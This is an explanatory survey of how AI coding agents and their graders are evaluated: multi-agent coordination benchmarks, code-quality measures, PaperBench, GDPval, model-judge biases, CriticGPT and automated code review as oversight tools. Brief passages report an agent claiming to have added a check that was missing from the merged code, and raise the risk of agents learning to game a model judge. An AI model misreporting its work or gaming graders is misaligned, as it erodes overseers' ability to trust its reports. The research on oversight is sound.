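- *Commitment* (32%): an agent did not do what it had promised. One said that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code.
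- *Communication* (26%): the agents failed to exchange something they needed to know. One asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?", and got no answer.

With only 50 cases, the order of these causes is uncertain. The failures also partly reflect the set-up, because neither agent sees the merged code or can repair it. Carlini's agents merged constantly and tested the combined program, so they could correct many of their collisions.

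Newer models have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark built from 155 pairs of requests. The agents start out unaware of each other, as they might if two developers assigned them work separately. In *contradictory* pairs, both requests affect the same code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and their versions work separately but not together. In *complementary* pairs, the two pieces of code have to connect, and might fail because one supplies a list where the other needs a dictionary.

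The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests. The open-weight figures are averages over six combinations of model and agent software.

| | Opus 4.8, one agent with both requests | Opus 4.8, two unaware agents | Open-weight models, one agent with both requests | Open-weight models, two unaware agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pairs | 62% | 16% | 60% | 19% |
| Complementary pairs | 86% | 57% | 72% | 53% |

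Telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Some agents read messages too late, and others agreed on a design but did not follow it. When the agents took turns on the same copy of the code, they succeeded about half the time on both kinds of pair. This supports the idea that seeing another agent's finished code helps more than being told about it, although taking turns would be far too slow with a hundred agents.

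Mediratta and colleagues kept contradictory pairs only if combining the two reference solutions failed, so every such pair requires the agents to adapt to each other. These figures therefore don't measure how often agents collide on real projects. Collisions can be hard to notice. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to find patches that merge without visible conflict but produce a program that behaves wrongly.

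### Each agent's contribution

A joint score does not identify the agent responsible for a failure. Both agents in a CooperBench pair get the same result, even if one did everything it had promised. Scoring each agent on its own feature would hide failures in the combined program, because ParallACT's agents generally passed the tests for their own requests even when that program failed. It could also undervalue work like that of the agent that merged duplicate code in the compiler project, which may never have made a failing test pass but could have saved the other agents a great deal of work.

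One way to estimate an agent's contribution would be to repeat the project without it and compare the results. For the compiler, doing this once for each of the 16 agents would cost around $300,000, and each result would partly reflect chance.

Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 record how teams of agents work. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) has teams build ten applications based on university projects, and varies how the teams are organised, including who owns each part and who can reject a claim that the work is finished. When the result scores badly, a log shows whether the team spent its time coding, coordinating, waiting for a slow model or repairing a bad merge. *AsynCodeBench* (2026) tracks the dependencies between agents' work as it progresses, and reports that task results can hide unresolved coordination failures. *SWE-Team-Bench*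 (2026) divides information and authority among the agents, but scores only whether the team delivers a correct patch. Logs of teamwork can help a developer find out what went wrong, but they do not provide a fair way to divide the credit.

### Measuring a design by later changes

Carlini saw the weakness of the compiler's design when new features kept breaking old ones. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, try to measure this kind of problem by making agents extend their own earlier code. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called *checkpoints*. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the internal design and build on it at later checkpoints.

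One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint it has to search only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the code's structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. If testing stopped at the first checkpoint, an agent that scattered rules for Python throughout its program could get the same full score as one that kept the rules for each language in one replaceable part. But the agent with scattered rules would have to rewrite much of its code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

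At each checkpoint the researchers run hidden tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, and calculate two measures of code quality. *Erosion* measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Its starting point is *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every branch. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

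Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 4 and one 100-line function with a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one has a mass of 200. Erosion is therefore 200/360, or 56%. Splitting the large function into five simple ones would reduce erosion to zero.

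*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are either duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. A mistake at an early checkpoint can make all the later ones fail, because the old tests continue to apply. Without those old tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. Erosion increased in 77% of attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the model wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven settings.

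For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects, mostly written by people. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in these projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, and verbosity nearly seven times as fast. This difference in speed is less reliable than the averages because an agent's step is a whole new feature, while the steps in the existing projects are randomly sampled changes that may be tiny or months apart.

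Telling agents to avoid bloated code made a large difference. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the existing projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. In most cases, quality still declined as the programs grew.

The cleaner code did not help the agent pass later checkpoints. GPT 5.5's rate of passing every test dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%, and from 28.1% to 24.0% without the old tests. Some of the drop may be an artefact of the comparison, which used each model's best run with the ordinary prompt as the baseline. The instructions may also have interfered with the model's work, or the problems, which have only three to eight checkpoints, may be too short for a good design to help. But some benefit should have appeared if erosion and verbosity were good measures of how much a design hinders later work, so they are so far better evidence of what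 the code looks like than of how hard it is to change.

The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but this doesn't isolate the effect of design either, because later checkpoints may be harder and the agent has more code to read by then. A more direct test would give the same agent the same change to make in two programs that behave identically but have different designs, then compare the cost and the number of failures. SlopCodeBench cannot provide this comparison because each agent extends only its own program.

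Neither quality measure would detect the flaw in the online shop's cache, because the three lines that delete old prices add no complex function and hardly any duplication. A later checkpoint that introduced the weekend discount could expose the flaw if its tests changed a price while the old one was still in memory. The result therefore depends on which changes the benchmark's builders choose. A search tool designed to make adding languages easy will do well if later checkpoints add languages, but may do badly if they change the format of the search results.

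## Grading long work by rubric and expert comparison: PaperBench and GDPval

A repeated experiment, a legal memo or a slide deck has no test suite or reference program, so grading it takes judgement. OpenAI published two benchmarks for such work in 2025. In PaperBench, agents reproduce research papers, and a model grades the results against a weighted rubric. In GDPval, professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which.

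### From a research paper to a list of criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent receives a paper, with some clarifications from its authors, and has to write code that repeats the experiments. It may use the internet but not the authors' own code, and it never sees the rubric. The researchers then copy its work to a fresh computer and run its script, `reproduce.sh`, which has to generate all the results again. This lets them distinguish results the code produced from numbers the agent typed into a file.

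Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked it. They started from the paper's main contributions and kept splitting them into smaller requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. This took many tens of hours per paper. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest criteria, each of which a submission either passes or fails. They come in three types:

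- *Code development* criteria ask whether the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- *Execution* criteria ask whether running the script carried out a particular step.
- *Result match* criteria ask whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Only matching results show that an agent has replicated the paper. The other two types give it credit for partial progress.

Each criterion is weighted by its importance, not its difficulty. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and this repeats up to the top of the tree.

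Suppose a paper presents a way to compress a language model and claims that accuracy falls by less than one point on two datasets. A small invented rubric for it might have three branches, with the weights shown in brackets:

| Branch | Criterion | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (2) | Compression method (2) | pass | pass |
| | Code to test on the first dataset (1) | pass | pass |
| | Code to test on the second dataset (1) | fail | pass |
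| Execution (1) | Test run on the first dataset (1) | pass | fail |
| | Test run on the second dataset (1) | fail | fail |
| Results (1) | Accuracy falls by less than one point on both (1) | fail | fail |

Agent A scores 75% for code, 50% for execution and 0% for results. Its total is (2 × 75 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 50%. Agent B wrote every piece of code correctly, but its compression code saves the model in a format that its test code cannot read, so neither test runs. It scores 100%, 0% and 0%, which also gives a total of 50%.

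The two agents tie, although only A has anything that works. On the code criteria alone, B would score 100% and A 75%. PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark, grades only those criteria and never runs the script.

Agents in 2025 had much the same trouble as B. When made to keep working for the full 12 hours, OpenAI's o1 earned 43.3% on code development, 4.5% on execution and nothing on results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score in the main experiment, 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the recruits' best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. They too lost most of their marks on execution and results, scoring 72.4% for code development, 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results.

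### Testing the judge

Grading a single submission by hand took experts tens of hours in early trials, so Starace and colleagues used a model, o3-mini, as the grader. It grades one criterion at a time, using the paper and the relevant files. If the submission is too long to read in full, the model first ranks the files and reads only the ten that seem most relevant. It then describes a correct solution, compares this with the files and decides whether the submission meets the criterion.

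To measure the judge's errors, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand. On average, o3-mini agreed with them on 83% of the criteria, compared with 48% for random guessing. The larger o1 reached 84% but cost $830 per submission instead of $66. Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would cost $1,200 per submission, for 12 hours of work at an assumed $100 an hour. Evaluating one model means grading 60 submissions, three for each of the 20 papers, which would take experts 720 hours or cost about $4,000 with o3-mini.

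The judge was much better at checking results than at reading code. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false passes and false fails and is 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.94 on result match criteria and 0.72 on code development. This is not surprising, since a number in an output file is easy to compare with a number in a paper, whereas code can look right but fail when it runs. Code-Dev uses only code development criteria, which the judge grades least accurately.

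The test also treated the human grades as correct, though experts can make mistakes. It used ordinary partial replications, but an agent trained against the judge might learn to write code that gets a higher grade than it deserves. Starace and colleagues left tests with deliberately misleading submissions to future work.

### Professionals compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including software development, law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs and supplied the finished work. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours, and a few take weeks. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and reported its results on those.

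To grade a task, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model this way takes more than 1,980 hours. The experts could sometimes guess who had done the work, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

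Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

GDPval also provides some evidence on whether judging work is easier than producing it. Experts took 109 minutes on average to review work on a task they had not graded before, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the task. Reviewing still used up much of the time that AI could save. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as a person, but a professional who tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the task if it was not good enough would have worked only 1.12 times as fast as one without AI.

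### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues count two graders as agreeing fully if they give the same verdict, half if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and not at all if they pick opposite winners. By this measure, agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between the experts and an automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5.

Two graders who chose at random would agree half the time, so those rates show less agreement than they seem to. High agreement can also be weak evidence that a grader is good when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o beat the professionals in only 12.5% of comparisons, so, ignoring ties, a grader that always picked the human's work would have agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time. Agreement is a better test of a grader when the two sides are closely matched, and Patwardhan and colleagues found the lowest agreement in those cases.

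The five-point difference in agreement rates also understates how much less accurate the automated grader is than the experts. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, nobody calls a tie, and graders make mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability *p*, two experts agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so their 70.8% agreement implies that *p* is about 82%. An automated grader that agrees with such experts 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time, so it would make about 26 mistakes in 100 comparisons, compared with about 18 for an expert.

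Some comparisons may have no single right answer, just as METR's maintainers differed over patches that their projects had already merged. When OpenAI had other experts review GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of ratings. Averaging over 1,980 comparisons largely removes random disagreement of this kind, but it doesn't remove a preference that most graders share.

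### What each method misses

If a rubric for the online shop's loyalty scheme omits returned orders, a program that lets customers keep all their points after a return can pass every criterion. An expert comparing two versions can test things that aren't on a list, and might try returning something. But the expert has only an hour or two, and may spend it on what is easy to see, such as a clear page showing the points balance.

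A rubric can also deliberately omit a check that the judge lacks the information to make. The model judge for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of business projects, sees the submitted work but not the sources it cites. Its instructions, published in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, are to check only that citations are present, specific and well-formed, so an invented citation could pass. In a legal benchmark from the same firm, judges compare the work with its source documents, and a serious fabrication reduces the score to zero even if the work meets every other criterion.

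Expert comparisons are more likely than rubrics to reward polish. In GDPval, Opus 4.1 stood out for the appearance of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for accuracy, yet Opus 4.1 had the better overall result. OpenAI also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a prompt that was mostly about formatting. This does not prove that the experts gave too much weight to appearance, since cut-off text does make a slide worse, and models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions. However, a single verdict does not show how much of the judgment was based on appearance and how much on content.

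Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tries to separate substance from presentation by combining a rubric with comparisons. The pass-or-fail rubric covers the instructions, the evidence and the conclusions. Model judges then compare each submission with another model's, once for the quality of its analysis and once for its presentation. The headline rating merges all three results, but a reader who cares only about substance can look at the separate results.

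Both methods can hide how serious a mistake is. In GDPval, experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losing work as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. The win rate counts these the same as a usable report slightly worse than the human's. A rubric's weighted average can likewise stay high despite a fatal flaw if the work passes many small checks, which FrontierCode's blockers are meant to prevent.

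### Biases of model judges

A model judge may score work higher when it resembles its own. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when it assessed strong OpenAI models, and came closest to the level of agreement between experts when it assessed other companies' models. They link this to earlier research in which models favoured their own answers. That explanation is plausible, but lower agreement alone does not show whose work the grader favoured. The grader could also run only Python, so OpenAI excluded three of the five software development tasks when it measured agreement.

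Model judges can also be too strict about code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements. The models find faults in code that does not need correcting, and so fail some code that should pass.

An evaluator can look for bias by changing something that should not affect the verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of three model judges on software work, leaves the code unchanged and adds a long self-justifying note to one of two candidates. If the verdict then shifts towards that candidate, the judge is responding to the note. In another test, the judge is told that people prefer a certain programming style and that one candidate matches it.

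A longer answer can score higher even when the judge is unbiased, because it has more chances to meet rubric criteria. Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it scores answers to medical questions.

Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for AA-Briefcase to reduce favouritism. Only one judge decides each comparison or criterion, so any favouritism is spread across the benchmark, but the other judges cannot overrule a biased verdict. Using several judges also does not protect against a bias that all three companies' judges share.

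Comparisons may work better than these problems suggest. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers. A judge can get many individual comparisons wrong and still rank models correctly, provided its mistakes do not favour any of them. But checking rankings against accuracy requires correct answers, which many GDPval tasks do not have.

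### Scores in late 2026

The 2025 scores on PaperBench are far out of date. In August 2026 the Chinese AI developer Qwen reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. These are Code-Dev scores, so they should be compared with o1's 43.4% on that version, not with the 21.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the full benchmark.

Part of the rise could come from a change of judge, since Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of o3-mini. Newer models may also have seen the original authors' code in training, a risk that Starace and colleagues expected to grow. Neither seems likely to account for a rise of almost 50 points, and agents have clearly become much better at writing research code. But Code-Dev scores don't show whether that code reproduces the papers' findings. Agent B in the worked example would score 100% on Code-Dev, and o1's results on the two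 versions were only weakly correlated.

The most current GDPval ranking uses models instead of professionals as judges. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has them compare two models' work on the 220 public tasks and converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a rating depends on whom a player beats. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating is uncertain by about 25 points, so the order of the three could easily be different. Under the standard Elo formula, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

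The first version had a single judge. According to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Calls Out GDPval-AA Benchmark as Uninformative*, Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, objected to having Google's Gemini 3.1 judge other models' work on public questions. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that Artificial Analysis switched to a panel of three judges in June 2026 and set the scale so that the human experts' work scored about 1000. Version 2.1 instead fixes one of DeepSeek's models at 1600, so its ratings do not directly show how today's models compare with professionals. Even on the June scale, a rating above 1000 meant that other models preferred the work to the experts', which is weaker evidence than the judgment of someone who does the job.

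### Rubric grading as a form of oversight

Having a model grade work against a rubric is a modest form of scalable oversight. Experts write the rubric once, grade a few examples by hand to measure the model's errors, and leave thousands of further verdicts to the model. Anyone who doubts a verdict can check that one criterion in about 15 minutes. Task decomposition, which researchers have proposed for work that no single person could judge, also splits a large judgement into small ones.

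PaperBench's experts could have graded every submission themselves given enough time, so the benchmark does not go that far. The model saves them work, but they still have to know what a good replication looks like. Starace and colleagues found that early 2025 models summarised papers well but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

Better model judges may be able to grade with less detailed rubrics. In a preliminary test on one submission, the researchers merged the lower branches of the rubric, which cut the grading cost to a tenth and made the judge only slightly less accurate. But a shorter rubric leaves more decisions to the model, and in METR's tests people were still better than models at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts would still have to grade some work by hand to check the model's decisions.

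## CriticGPT: a model that helps people find bugs

A *critic* is a model trained to point out faults in another model's work. Unlike PaperBench's model judge, which gives the verdict in an expert's place, a critic leaves the verdict to a person. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tried this on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the first test of scalable oversight on real output from a coding assistant. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model, so its scores are outdated, but the problems they ran into still apply.

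One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check (`/safedir_old` would, for example). A reader who missed this can confirm it in seconds, which is the advantage Christiano expected from such assistants. CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the task did not require anything else.

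### Bugs with a known answer

A rater who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't tell whether a critique has missed something, and may not be able to check its more obscure claims. When contractors compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Many of those answers also had no serious faults.

McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug at least once in three tries, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. In the online shop, a contractor might delete one of the three lines that clear old prices and note that bulk price changes now leave the old price in the cache. Anyone rating critiques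 of that code can then check whether each one mentions the missing line. Contractors agreed with each other much more often on questions like this than on whether a critique was thorough or petty.

Training then took three steps:

1. The contractor who had inserted the bug compared several critiques of the altered code. They scored each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial points or invented faults, and on how good it was overall.
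2. The researchers trained a *reward model* to predict the overall rankings.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse in automated evaluations, even on bugs ChatGPT made itself. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much initial training compute to catch as many inserted bugs, though they called this a naive extrapolation.

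### Thoroughness against invented faults

A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. *Recall* is the share of real bugs that a critique reports, and *precision* is the share of its reported bugs that are real. Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa.

The researchers controlled this balance with a search. Each of CriticGPT's comments begins with a quotation from the code, so a program can force another comment by starting a new quotation. The program samples four versions of the first comment, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces four versions of a further comment on each. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest total:

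total = reward score + bonus × number of comments

Suppose a program has five real faults and the search has produced three critiques, with these invented scores:

| Critique | Comments | Real faults reported | Reward score | Total with no bonus | Total with bonus 0.2 | Total with bonus 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
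| C | 6 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

With no bonus, the program picks A, which has 100% precision but only 40% recall. A bonus of 0.2 selects B (75% precision, 60% recall), and a bonus of 0.4 selects C (67% precision, 80% recall). Developers can change the bonus without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate and very expensive round of data collection. Their usual setting produced four comments on average.

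### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write critiques. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors came from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poorer results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They thought some people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to typical paid reviewers, not to the best experts.

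The margins were smaller on naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, and to unaided people's just as often. They preferred critiques from people working with CriticGPT to those from unaided people 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this last result by saying that people with help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". But the figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, which is a weaker result than assisted people reaching the right verdict more often.

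People in these teams started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those of people working alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, count this as a case where the team failed to outperform the AI alone. McAleese and colleagues stress that CriticGPT alone did not achieve as good a balance of thoroughness and accuracy at any search setting. Both descriptions are accurate, because the people helped mostly by removing false alarms.

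CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Second contractors who reviewed the answers CriticGPT had criticised, and could see its critiques, substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

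One experiment directly measured whether people reached the right verdict, and the critic did not significantly help them. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem passed the tests, without running any code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, and the researchers suspected that a single critique was too little effort to find the remaining bugs. They used an early critic without the search, so the result is weak evidence about what a better critic could do. But this was their closest test of what oversight needs, and a preference for longer lists of bugs does not make up for the lack of a significant benefit. They also did not test whether a model trained on critic-assisted ratings would write better code.

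### Whether inserted bugs resemble real ones

Inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. CriticGPT learned to skip several kinds of error that contractors had rarely inserted. Before the researchers added the search, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. Even the natural bugs were a favourable sample, because a person had already noticed each one, and the faults that matter most for oversight are those that nobody noticed.

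McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, which might make them more like a model's own mistakes. Later attempts show that training does not guarantee this. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one model both to break working programs and to repair them, and finds that the bugs become less realistic if the only goal is to make tests fail. It counters this by tying the bugs to reference examples. In mathematics, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of inserted errors that were too simple, such as confusing two variables. *SPC* (2025) keeps an inserted reasoning error only if a model solves the problem at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This checks that the error does damage, but not that a model would make it.

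The same difficulty affects critics that learn from benchmarks. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 150,000 pieces of work that agents had done for real users. For some of these, they could measure how much of the agent's code survived in the final merged change. They then tested how often a critic scored a successful piece of work higher than an unsuccessful one. Critics trained only on benchmark runs did so 45% to 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

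### Critics for long agent runs

The answers CriticGPT was trained on averaged only a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), about the length of a short program. The model could not look through a repository, and OpenAI later judged it unsuitable for deployment, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Its format also assumes that each fault is in a particular piece of code that the critic can quote. In the online shop, the weekend discount goes wrong because its author did not know to add a line that clears the old price from the cache. The critic could quote the discount code, but that code looks correct to anyone who has not also read the caching code.

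Missing code was the most common fault in a study of weaker models reviewing a stronger agent's work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in Python projects. Of the 101 attempts that failed hidden tests, 76 left out something the issue required. In one, Django was supposed to reject any setting other than true or false. The agent added a check and a test for it, but the code still accepted the number 1 because Python treats it as equal to true. In a preliminary sample, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, accepted all nine patches with omissions when given only the code changes.

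Guo and colleagues then gave six reviewing models an organised summary of each attempt, including possible omissions that nobody had checked. On 122 further patches, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective ones but also rejected 62% of the good ones. When the researchers added the results of the official tests, GPT-4.1 judged every patch correctly. That is less impressive because the same tests determined which patches counted as correct. Even with the test results, another model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rejected 47% of the good patches.

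In real use there are no official tests, so Guo and colleagues had a model write them. They kept a test only if it failed on the code before the patch. A review process built on these tests rejected 76% of defective patches, but also 66% of good ones. Only 30% of the patches that passed their generated test were good, compared with about 26% of all patches, so passing was very weak evidence that a patch was good.

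The record of the agent's work, including its messages, commands and test results, may also help reviewers. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave such records to AI reviewers of 339 programming attempts. In one attempt, the agent had to extend cattrs, a library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers supply their own conversion functions. The agent wrote that the new code would still call those functions. This message led one reviewer to test the new code with a function that always returned 999, and the result was 1.

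To measure recall, Luo and colleagues had a model compare each attempt with a reference solution and list the problems, 882 in all. The table gives the average share of these problems that reviewers found.

| What the reviewer received besides the code | Recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record | 25.9% |
| Only the messages | 29.0% |
| The full record, with instructions to draw up a list of questions linked to evidence in it | 30.4% |

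Reviewers with the full record opened only about 10% of its text, which may be why a shorter or better organised version helped more. On the 51 problems that explained why an attempt had failed its tests, the list of questions raised recall from 22.9% to 40.4%. Reviewers who saw only the code did not receive the user's request, so some of the gain over reviewing the code alone may come from knowing the task. But all three versions of the record included the request, so knowing the task cannot explain why the other two helped more than the full record. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the reviewers' complaints were false, so the extra recall may have come with more false complaints.

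The reviewer was always GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did worst on code that the same model had written. Its recall on that code was about 16% when it saw only the code, and slightly lower when it saw the full record. The model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, or its code may contain subtler ones. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) finds related weaknesses in models that judge long runs step by step. They miss small errors buried in long text and fail to notice when an agent keeps repeating a failed action.

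A critic can also comment while the agent is still working. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to read an agent's work every five or ten steps and give general advice, for example that it was stuck in a loop. With this advice, six larger agents improved their scores on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. This is good evidence that a small model can notice useful things about a larger model's long run. But the critic advises the agent, not a person, and only the hidden tests measure whether the advice worked.

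### What people do with a critic's help

A correct critique can still mislead by drawing attention away from what it doesn't mention. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gave 29 professional developers automated reviews from GPT-4. The developers adopted 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it flagged. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), such reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

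Without a critic, people depend heavily on visible signs of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug. They readily noticed the bug when it made a check fail. When the checks passed, they often missed it while feeling highly confident, and some saw evidence of the bug but misread it.

The form of the help also matters. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on fact-checking AI-written sentences. Their AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But people did better than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure, and leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. When they saw its verdict, explanation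 and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. After enough practice, even seeing only the evidence stopped helping them.

Although reviewing code differs from fact-checking, Guo and colleagues' reviewing models also did better with test results than with unchecked warnings. CriticGPT's comments are more like the warnings, since each one states a conclusion and argues for it. A critic for long agent runs might help more by supplying a failing test or the relevant step in the agent's record.

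Nobody appears to have tested this yet with people reviewing long agent runs. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes such an experiment, in which reviewers of real agent pull requests would see either the code changes alone, the agent's raw record, or selected evidence from that record. The main measure would be how often reviewers approve an incorrect change.

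## Automated code review at OpenAI

Unlike CriticGPT, OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code. By late 2025 it was reviewing every pull request in the company's internal repositories. OpenAI tuned it to raise few false alarms and accepted that it would miss more bugs. Engineers change their code after about half of its comments, but nobody knows how many serious bugs it misses.

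### What the reviewer reads and runs

OpenAI released the reviewer in September 2025 as part of its coding agent, Codex. Most earlier tools gave a model only the *diff* (the lines a change adds and removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. That is fast, but a diff doesn't show how the rest of the program depends on those lines. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the actual change, follows dependencies through the codebase, and runs code and tests to check that the change works.

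When checking the online shop's weekend discount, the reviewer could search for other code that changes prices and find that all three places also delete the stored copy. It could then test for a bug by loading a product page, applying the discount and loading the page again. If the page still showed Friday's price, the reviewer could report the bug and the steps to reproduce it.

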